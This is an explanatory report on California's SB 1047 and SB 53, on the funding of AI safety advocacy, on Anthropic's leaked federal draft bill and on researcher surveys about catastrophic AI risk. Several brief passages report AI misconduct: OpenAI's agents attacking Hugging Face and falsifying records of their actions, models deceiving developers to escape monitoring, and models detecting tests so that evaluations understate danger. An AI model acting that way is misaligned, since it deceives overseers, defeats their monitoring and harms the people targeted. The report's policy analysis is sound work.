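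In April, the bill had 38 listed supporters besides its sponsors. They were mostly AI safety groups, start-ups and investors, but also included two student groups and an ironworkers' council. The nine listed opponents were all business associations. No frontier developer was on either list, although several large technology companies belonged to the associations. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill.

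### Testing the objections against the text

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce claimed that SB 1047 made training impossible because developers had to determine that a model was safe before training it, but couldn't do so without training it. The committee's staff correctly pointed out that a developer only had to decide whether it could determine that the model was safe, and could still train it with safeguards if it couldn't. But the staff also thought most developers would be unable to make that determination, so the exemption for models found safe would have been of little use.

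The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would hurt start-ups. The warning had some basis in the February text. Suppose a model capable enough to be covered cost $100 million to train in 2024, and that cost halved every year. By 2027 a start-up could train an equally capable model for $12.5 million and would fall under the law. Wiener told the committee that the duties would apply only to models costing over $100 million, but his text didn't yet contain that limit. The final text did, so the objection then held only for start-ups that built on larger companies' models.

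Open-source developers, who publish models for others to copy and change, had a stronger case. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that a shutdown duty and liability for other people's misuse would discourage them from publishing. The bill's February text defined a full shutdown to include all copies and derivative models in a person's custody or control, which left it unclear how far a developer's duty reached. The final text resolved her objection about shutdown by limiting the duty to models the developer controlled. Her objection about liability remained, because developers still had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not pose unreasonable risks, and they could not fix copies that others had already downloaded.

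Andrew Ng, another Stanford computer scientist, thought lawmakers should regulate applications of AI and leave the general technology alone. He was right that SB 1047 regulated the technology, but whether that was a mistake depends on which danger the law is meant to prevent. A rule on medical software can protect patients. However, someone making a weapon will not comply with a rule on applications, and a model that escapes its developer's control has no application to regulate.

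Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the claim about think tanks most directly, calling existential risk an illusion that a few of them had promoted. A group from the AI safety movement did co-sponsor the bill. But the disagreement also divided the field's leading scientists. Hinton and Bengio, on the other side, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Rep. Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. They thought it lacked a sound basis in evidence and relied on testing standards that did not yet exist. They were right about the standards, and the August amendments did little to address the problem. Lofgren also complained that the bill focused on existential risk at the expense of harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Ro Khanna, one of the eight, later planned a temporary ban.

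### What changed before the final vote

In April 2024, an amended version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the safety finding a "limited duty exemption". The version that the legislature passed in late August dropped the exemption. Before training a model, developers would still have needed a safety protocol and a means of shutting the model down. They would have assessed its dangers later, before using or releasing it, when they had a trained model to test.

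The outside audit requirement in SB 1047 can be traced with some confidence to the Future of Life Institute, the research organisation that organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The bill's February text mentioned outside audits only "as appropriate". The institute asked in writing for either state audits or compulsory independent ones, and the committee's staff suggested something similar. The final bill required a yearly outside audit from 2026. The institute also asked Wiener to delete the $500 million damage thresholds, but he kept them.

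Anthropic had written to Wiener in July, offering support if he amended the bill. It wanted him to abandon the Frontier Model Division and to concentrate enforcement on companies whose failures led to harm. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists new versions on 19 and 22 August. Wiener said that the August changes addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. They had these effects:

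- The bill no longer created the Frontier Model Division, though a smaller Board of Frontier Models took over some of its work.
- Civil penalties replaced the threat of prosecution for perjury.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" where they had previously had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety.
- The heaviest fines applied only if a violation caused harm or created an imminent danger.
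- A company that modified someone else's model became responsible for it only if it spent more than $10 million.

The first and fourth match Anthropic's requests most closely. But Anthropic did not get everything it wanted, because the Attorney General could still ask a court for an order before any harm occurred. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and Meta remained opposed.

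Salib later defended the bill as light-touch because it imposed no particular safety measure. That description is slightly too generous, since the bill required a shutdown capability. His claim that the sponsors answered complaints about vagueness is better supported. For instance, they excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

### The veto and the evidence Newsom wanted

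The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do and how their abilities were developing.

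Newsom did not say what evidence would have satisfied him. He might have accepted a test showing that a model could help make a weapon, a trend in such tests, or an accident. He asked three academics and policy experts to advise him on guardrails: Li, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

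### What the working group concluded

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. Its reviewers came from both sides of the dispute and included the sceptic Arvind Narayanan, as well as Bengio and Salib. Rishi Bommasani had also been first author of the 2024 appeal for a high standard of evidence, which Li had signed too.

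The group's view of evidence was closer to that of SB 1047's supporters than its membership might suggest. It held that sound policy should draw on "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis", including simulations and comparisons with other industries. Its members wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that one would do great damage. The example supports the general principle better than it supports forecasts about AI, which have no theory comparable to nuclear physics behind them.

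The group adopted the International AI Safety Report's division of risks by strength of evidence. The evidence was clear for scams, sexual deepfakes, bias and privacy violations, and unclear but growing for AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, loss of control and large effects on employment. The group advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk. Because evidence was lacking on some risks, it concluded that the state should first adopt rules that produce it.

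They also listed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in a test. Anthropic had added precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early warning level for cyberattacks. Some models could detect when people were testing them, so tests might understate the danger.

This evidence was closer to what Newsom had requested than anything the legislature had in early 2024. But it consisted of test results, many of them from the developers. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial later found no significant benefit for novices, so the group's caution about the strength of the evidence has held up better than its most alarming examples.

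Bommasani and colleagues recommended public disclosure of safety practices, whistleblower protections, reporting of harmful incidents and independent checks on companies' claims. Like Casper and colleagues, they cited the tobacco and oil industries to support independent checks. They did not accuse AI companies of similar conduct, and noted that many had published safety frameworks voluntarily.

### SB 53 beside SB 1047

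The Senate approved an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, before the report appeared, and Wiener added the main transparency duties in July. A California Legislature analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists the sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Two of the three, including Encode under its longer name, had also sponsored SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, the Assembly passed it by 45 to 7, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

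In another California Legislature analysis, legislative staff described the bill as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also finds key elements of the report in the bill. The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with SB 53 as enacted (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The last column gives the most likely source of each change, often inferred from who had asked for it.

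| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Likely source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Unclear, though the report wanted thresholds suited to their purpose |
| Preventing harm | Take reasonable care, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No general duty | Industry objections, and the report's emphasis on transparency |
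| Safety plan | Publish and follow a plan that would meet the duty of care | Publish and follow a plan covering ten subjects | Sponsors and report, with the legal standard removed |
| Each new model | Keep test records and send the state a compliance statement | Publish a report, with risk assessments if the company is large | Report |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down models under the developer's control | None | Industry and open-source developers |
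| Audits | Yearly, by an outsider | None; describe any use of outside assessors | Probably industry, since the report favoured outside checks |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Sponsors and report for the duty; unclear for the deadline |
| Internal use | Same duty of care as for a release | Send the state confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Unclear |
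| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Adds special protection for employees who manage serious safety risks | Sponsors and report for the protection; unclear for the narrower group |
| Cloud providers | Check customers able to train a covered model | None | Unclear |
| Largest fines | 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent, after harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation, with no harm needed | Probably industry |

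Most of SB 53 was already in SB 1047. The working group independently supported the parts about information, and Wiener dropped most of the rest. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, the largest fine for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million, but the state can now fine a company that breaks its own safety plan even if nobody gets hurt.

SB 53's lighter duties seem to explain Newsom's change of mind much better than his stated objection to selecting models by size. The new law keeps the same compute threshold as SB 1047, and it applies whether a model is used in a hospital or a video game. It does require the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions each year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

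The drafters also improved the test of marginal risk. SB 1047 would have excluded harm from information that people could get from sources other than a covered model, including a smaller chatbot. SB 53 excludes such harm only if the information is available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse dangerous advice by showing that an older chatbot gave it too.

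### The first year of SB 53

Anthropic published a framework for complying with the law in December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers may put the required information about a new model in a system card. Anthropic's 2026 system cards include results on biological weapons, which are the kind of evidence the law was meant to make public. But Anthropic published such cards before the law required anything, so they don't show how much the law added. Legislators were thinking of developers whose reporting fell short. They found that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

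The public can't yet count the incidents that companies reported in 2026, because individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. The summaries of risks from internal use are also exempt. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027.

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting duty. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. OpenAI might still have had to report that its agents falsified records of their actions, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. But such deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company could argue in good faith that it didn't. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own without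 a user's request, even if no one was hurt, as long as the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53, the lighter law, makes it harder to learn from near misses that might settle the argument about evidence. The sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act removed the injury requirement from their version.

### Lighter duties for the same dangers

SB 53 changed the duties in SB 1047 but kept the focus on catastrophes. In its opening findings, legislators cite concern about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They raised the property damage threshold from $500 million to $1 billion, replaced the undefined "mass casualties" with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and removed the open-ended category of other grave harms. But SB 53 is more explicit than SB 1047 about loss of control, the most speculative of the three dangers. It lists a model "evading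 the control of its frontier developer or user" as a separate route to catastrophe, whereas SB 1047 covered a model acting on its own mainly where its conduct would be a crime.

Critics who called the dangers speculative therefore won a change in what companies must do about them. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to persuade a court that it took reasonable care against an unprecedented disaster. SB 53 instead requires it to explain how it assesses the danger, keep its promises and avoid misleading people. The sponsoring groups got a law on the dangers they cared about, but without the duty they had wanted most. The reasoning for SB 53 came from a working group that included one of SB 1047's best-known opponents.

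It is harder to say how much of this was a response to weak evidence and how much to industry pressure, because both were reasons for lighter duties. Audits offer the best way to distinguish the two. The working group favoured independent checks because they produce evidence, but SB 53 does not require an outside audit. If legislators had cared only about learning more before they acted, they would have had good reason to keep the audits.

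## Who funds the research organisations, and does the money explain their positions?

A few wealthy donors pay for much of the research and advocacy on catastrophic AI risk, while technology companies and free-market donors pay for much of the work against strict rules. The money helps to explain how many people each side can employ, but it is weaker evidence of why they hold their views, since donors can choose groups that already agree with them. Some critics claim that a network of donors, companies and advocates manufactured the alarm of 2026. Many of the ties they describe are real, but the evidence that the network invented the danger is weak. Its supposed members also fell out in public in October over a bill that Anthropic had drafted.

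### Donors who worry about AI

The largest of these donors is probably Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its published grants include $55 million in 2019 for a new think tank at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Politico reported that the foundation gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. According to The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to effective altruism, the foundation has given the Center for AI Safety more than $12 million.

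Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By his own account, his donations funded about $51 million in grants in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, got most of its money from Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021, Buterin gave it cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million.

Some of these donors also invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* notes that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency financier who later went to prison for fraud, was another early investor. People who funded AI safety groups have also owned part of a company that calls for AI rules, which is a conflict of interest.

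The public record has gaps. American nonprofits must publish their tax returns, but the public copies usually leave out donors' names. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish every grant, and nobody has publicly audited Tallinn's figure.

The conflict of interest may grow. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic did so in November. Berger's projection covers every cause, but even a small part of that money would transform AI safety research. Much of the money for checking AI companies would then come from people whose wealth depends on those companies' share prices.

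### Companies and free-market donors

Trade groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress get their money from companies, including Amazon and Google. They name their members or partners but don't publish what each one pays. Google lists outside organisations that its American policy staff support. The list has included the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, without amounts. The industrialist Charles Koch co-founded Cato and has long supported the Mercatus Center, where Dean Ball worked when he opposed SB 1047. ALEC, which promotes the Right to Compute Act, doesn't publish a full list of its corporate members.

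Money for elections is easier to trace. Meta put $65 million into politics for the 2026 midterms and then took back $25 million, according to a reporter quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter, thezvi.

Some of the spending on this side is hidden too. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston describe Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors and has ties to an election committee backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz figures. They link that committee to several anonymous accounts that mocked its opponents, including one called "Doomers are dumb". Johnston runs a nonprofit that campaigns against AI companies, so his claims also need checking.

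These figures don't show which side spends more. A five-year university grant, a year of lobbying and an election campaign buy different things, and several of the largest sums on the companies' side are unknown.

### The charge of a coordinated network

David Sacks gave the charge its best-known name, the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He had left his formal role leading AI policy by April 2026, according to Smith's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (2026), but he still advises Trump. In September, Axios reported on a White House memo attacking effective altruism. The memo called the movement catastrophist, globalist and sectarian, according to Yáñez-Richards's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). It also accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", a jibe at members who worry about farmed animals, according to Khaleej Times'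 *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

Crozier (2026) made a narrower claim in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, arguing that allies of Anthropic back groups presented as independent.

The fullest version comes from the Stanford Review, a student publication, which alleges that effective altruists used the Hugging Face attack to win support for a slowdown they already wanted. In its account, two nonprofits with ties to the movement helped organise a letter from 1,300 AI company employees a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. METR and Redwood then supplied a technical report. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning, and days later Dario Amodei called for slower development.

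Many of the people involved have the same donors and know one another. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A senator who hears the same view from an advocacy group, an outside investigator and a forecaster may think three independent sources agree, when all three learned their views in the same circle and depend on the same foundation. The senator would then be more confident than the evidence justified, even if nobody had lied.

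Critics on the left distrust the donors for other reasons. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the philosophy gives billionaires a moral excuse for gathering wealth and power, though it acknowledges that many followers fund worthy projects.

### Checking the links

Several of The Stanford Review's links are weaker than they look. It notes that Reps. Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and that Anthropic ranks high among contributors to both men's campaigns. But federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates, so such rankings normally add up gifts from employees and from committees that employees fund. Obernolte had also published his draft on 4 June, almost seven weeks before the disclosure. Lieu may well have had text ready, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict, but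 The Stanford Review doesn't show that anyone in the network supplied it.

The article also says that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but he is one of its five founders, and the physicist Max Tegmark has long been its president. It ties Steven Adler, who helped organise the employees' letter, to effective altruism partly through his time at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder is better known for promoting technological and economic growth. It leaves out that Adler worked on safety at OpenAI, a more obvious reason for him to worry about the company's models. For several other people, the evidence includes an account on a web forum, which anyone can open.

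The account of Coxon's resignation is more convincing. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his warning from an account less than a week old. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, reposted the warning within 15 minutes. Somebody clearly planned the publicity, but people who resign in protest often do that, and agreeing a time with a newspaper doesn't show that anyone told Coxon what to believe.

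The Dossier has perhaps the best example of concealment. It reports that staff of the Center for AI Safety founded Humans First, a group meant to make AI safety appeal to conservatives, and that NBC News confirmed the connection. Conservatives who thought Humans First was a grassroots movement would have wanted to know who founded it.

Most of the other evidence is about shared funding. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* describes how users of X began tracing money after Coxon's post and kept arriving at effective altruism. But a map of grants will look like a conspiracy whenever one foundation dominates a field. If one foundation supports 15 of the 20 organisations working on a subject, 105 of the 190 possible pairs of organisations (55 percent) share that funder, even if none of them ever speak to each other.

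To show coordination, an investigator would need further evidence, such as a grant that required a certain conclusion, an agreed script, or drafts shared between groups before publication. The employees' letter meets that standard, since its organisers named the two nonprofits that helped. But open cooperation on a letter is ordinary politics, and business associations do the same when they sign a joint objection to a bill.

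The largest problem for the theory is that the Hugging Face attack really happened, although a network can decide how much to publicise such an event and perhaps how frightened people become. The Stanford Review itself concedes that the recommendations might reduce existential risk.

### Replies from the accused

Leaders of effective altruism deny that it works as a single body. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads the charity platform Giving What We Can, told AFP that the movement has no leader and is better for it. A movement without a leader can still depend on a few donors, however. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said that for many years the movement had given much more money to global health and development than to AI. That answers the charge that the movement is only about AI, but it doesn't settle whether the AI part has too much influence.

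The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, defends the movement in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He points out that Alan Turing warned in the 1950s that machines might outgrow human control. The fear is much older than the network accused of inventing it, although it could still be wrong and donors could still revive it.

Amodei says that he isn't part of the movement. Mowshowitz responds differently to people who call the warnings marketing. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, he argues that AI companies discourage employees from talking about extinction, and that the most worried often feel they have to resign before they speak. A company trying to spread fear would be unlikely to do that. His point counts against a campaign run by the companies, but it doesn't rule out one run by former employees.

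### Two kinds of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts towards the interests of the industry it is meant to restrain. Kevin Wei and three co-authors studied it in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) by interviewing 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda by influencing which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Seven mentioned influence over the media, and seven mentioned officials' tendency to defer to people with high status.

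These are the views of a small group of experts and can't show how often capture happens. The experts mainly worried that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. Critics of Anthropic usually fear instead that a large company will ask for heavy rules because its smaller rivals can't afford them.

HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes that accusation at length. The conservative site argues that the only people qualified to audit AI companies come from Anthropic's own circle, so compulsory audits would put Anthropic's friends in charge of its rivals. It also reproduces a complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in California and New York. By the usual formula, that would cover a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion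 tokens, which many companies outside the top few can build. If the duties were expensive and the bill had no exemption for smaller firms, the lower threshold would be a good reason to suspect capture.

The claim about auditors is weaker. If the government issued the licences, it would decide who could do the work, and the Trump administration has shown no sign of favouring Anthropic's allies.

### Anthropic's draft bill

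Anthropic's leaked draft bill is a better test because it shows what the company asked for in private. Politico published the text on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic shared it with a few congressional offices. The draft put a policy framework from June into legal language. Also in June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls "are not enough".

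The draft would have let the government stop a model only in an emergency that met the threshold of deaths or damage described earlier. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have given no special weight to the views of the department or the outside evaluators. The court would also have had to consider how stopping the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports Calvin's objection that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

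*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would have let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department but needed no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. If a strict evaluator charges $5 million and often finds problems, while a lenient one charges $1 million and rarely does, a developer under pressure to release a model has two reasons to choose the lenient one.

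The draft also overrode state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and barred states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin, who said the text had made him "viscerally angry", thought this would make it harder for a court to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, judged Anthropic by its own June framework. The framework said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. Bores considered the draft weaker than that, according to Mowshowitz's first post on the leak, also in thezvi. If he was right, the draft shouldn't have overridden any state laws under the framework's standard.

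Not all the reactions were hostile. Bullock gave Anthropic some credit for proposing "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" when its rivals had not. He and Hashim both thought the bill improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including by giving auditors better access to information and strengthening the rules on company security. Bullock also saw an honest reason to limit the government's emergency power, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse it. Anthropic had grounds for that fear because it had already clashed with the administration. But the limits would also protect its revenue, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

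### The company's answer and the November proposals

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. He said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, and that some members of Congress would support a bill only if it limited state or federal regulation. He promised to revise the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough". He wanted a meaningful legal test for stopping models, to prevent abuse, but agreed that the bar couldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power. He defended the threshold for catastrophe as a copy of California's, but accepted it was probably time to reconsider it.

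Mowshowitz answered that courts can weigh harms and benefits case by case for factory accidents, but that some mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted officials to be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. But he welcomed a provision letting a court halt a developer's internal use of a model, which he thought would have had no chance before the Hugging Face attack.

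On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They were risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The table compares the proposals with the earlier bills.

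| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's principles, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Licensed for the largest developers | Registered, with no licence | Government staff or licensed firms, with access like an employee's |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request | A government agency, under a set procedure |
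| Grounds for stopping it | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | Unacceptable risk, or abilities that outrun safeguards |
| State frontier laws | No new duties on the main subjects | Overridden on the main subjects | Stricter state laws allowed |
| Updating the rules | Officials can set standards | Congress must pass a new law | An agency sets thresholds and can extend the wait |

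Amodei also wants existing liability law to stay in force, so a company that followed every safety rule could still have to pay for harm it caused, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That would be a strange request from a company mainly seeking protection. But he proposed this after Democrats had won both chambers, when strong rules had become more likely whatever Anthropic wanted, so Anthropic may have given up little by changing its position.

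Bullock called Amodei's essay "a very good essay" but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He said in Common Dreams that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, its own draft, which did none of what Amodei now recommended. He proposed writing a strong bill and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it in public. He also predicted that Anthropic would resist strong state and federal laws. Its endorsement of California's SB 53 is some evidence against that prediction, though SB 53 was the lighter of Senator Wiener's two bills.

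Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned that Amodei's plan could itself lead to capture. They argued that nobody can reliably test what a model might do later, so official approval would reassure the public without making dangerous development safer.

### A quarrel inside the supposed network

Donors, companies and advocates did not act as one over Anthropic's draft. Encode, which receives money from Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute, attacked Anthropic, even though Tallinn had led the company's first investment round. Calvin, whom The Stanford Review had listed among Coxon's early promoters, became one of the draft's harshest critics about six weeks later. LawAI's position was consistent with what it had said before the quarrel, when it asked in June for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers in Obernolte's draft.

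The members of the supposed network all wanted frontier AI laws, and they share a vocabulary and many assumptions. But they disagreed over whether a state can halt a model and whether an auditor needs a licence, and these details determine how much a law would restrain Anthropic. On both points, the advocates wanted to restrain the company and it wanted to limit the restraint, as companies usually do.

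The draft therefore fits the kind of capture Wei's experts feared most, in which a company gets weaker rules. It fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic spreads alarm to win heavy regulation, although the low compute threshold could still have hurt smaller rivals. The leak also shows why disclosure matters, since Anthropic promised changes only after outsiders had read the text.

### What a funder's interest can show

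A funder's interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some danger is real. An independent laboratory would report the danger 90 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. After an alarming report, the legislator should raise the chance to 90 percent. Now suppose the laboratory depends on a worried donor and would raise the alarm 60 percent of the time, rather than 10, when the danger wasn't real. The same report should then raise the chance only to 60 percent. If the laboratory would raise the alarm whatever it found, the chance should stay at 50 percent, but it shouldn't fall below that because of the donor's money.

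Researchers also sometimes disappoint their funders. RAND's 2024 study of planned biological attacks found no measurable benefit from language models, although Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million the year before. One example can't prove that RAND is always independent, but it counts against the idea that the money determined the study's findings.

Google's support for Cato doesn't make Cato's argument for light rules wrong, and a trade group's estimate of compliance costs could be right. Readers should ask to see the method behind that estimate, as they would for an estimate of extinction risk from a group that Moskovitz funds.

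An organisation's funding matters more when nobody else can check its claims. Redwood's funding gives little reason to doubt the finding that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI confirmed it. But nobody can yet test an estimate of the chance of a disaster that has never happened, or of the value of inventions that a law might prevent, so readers have to rely much more on the judgement of whoever produced it.

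## What do people who build and study AI think, and how have they used their standing?

Many people who build or study AI think it could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree widely about the odds. In the largest recent survey of researchers, about half put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 1 percent or less. Some practitioners have used open letters, resignations and essays to call for slower development. Others argue that the fears are exaggerated or that they distract from harms already happening. Both groups know a great deal about the technology, but they aren't necessarily experts on how attackers behave, how to estimate probabilities, or law.

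### A survey of 1,580 researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. These figures include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

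AI Impacts published the answers 21 months after the researchers gave them. When they answered, no model could complete the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, and the Hugging Face attack was 19 months away. The publicity of 2026 therefore can't explain the worries they reported, but the survey doesn't show what they think now.

### Who replies, and how the wording changes the answer

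With a 10 percent response rate, the result depends heavily on who replied. Of those who did, 51 percent put the risk at 10 percent or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up about 34 percent of the people invited.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized an earlier round. Grace answers the common objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part so that the unconcerned would have a reason to reply. Grace also found that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans had the same median answer as everyone else, 5 percent. This is good evidence that committed activists didn't produce the 2023 result, but weaker evidence about researchers who find the subject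 silly and ignore surveys on it. The response rate has since fallen from 15 to 10 percent. The paper on the new survey says that the sample probably includes too few people from the frontier companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws on.

Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely a failure to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The second question covers only one of the possible causes, so its probability can't be higher. Yet the median answer to the second question was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the first.

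The answers about timing show a larger inconsistency. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same odds that every occupation could be automated by 2098. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, and the survey paper says the reason for the 56-year gap is unknown.

People who report a survey can also misstate its results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what share of them would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of the scenario, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated that claim. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel, objected that the question had not asked for a probability, and the institute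 corrected its report. An expert who was certain that rapid progress would not happen could still expect 23 percent of the panel to say that it had.

### Other surveys of experts and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel survey, which opened on 20 April, asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public when a model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The specialists therefore expected slower progress than the skilled general forecasters did. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the benchmark while the survey was still open, so some respondents may have answered with a different idea of what the best existing model could do.

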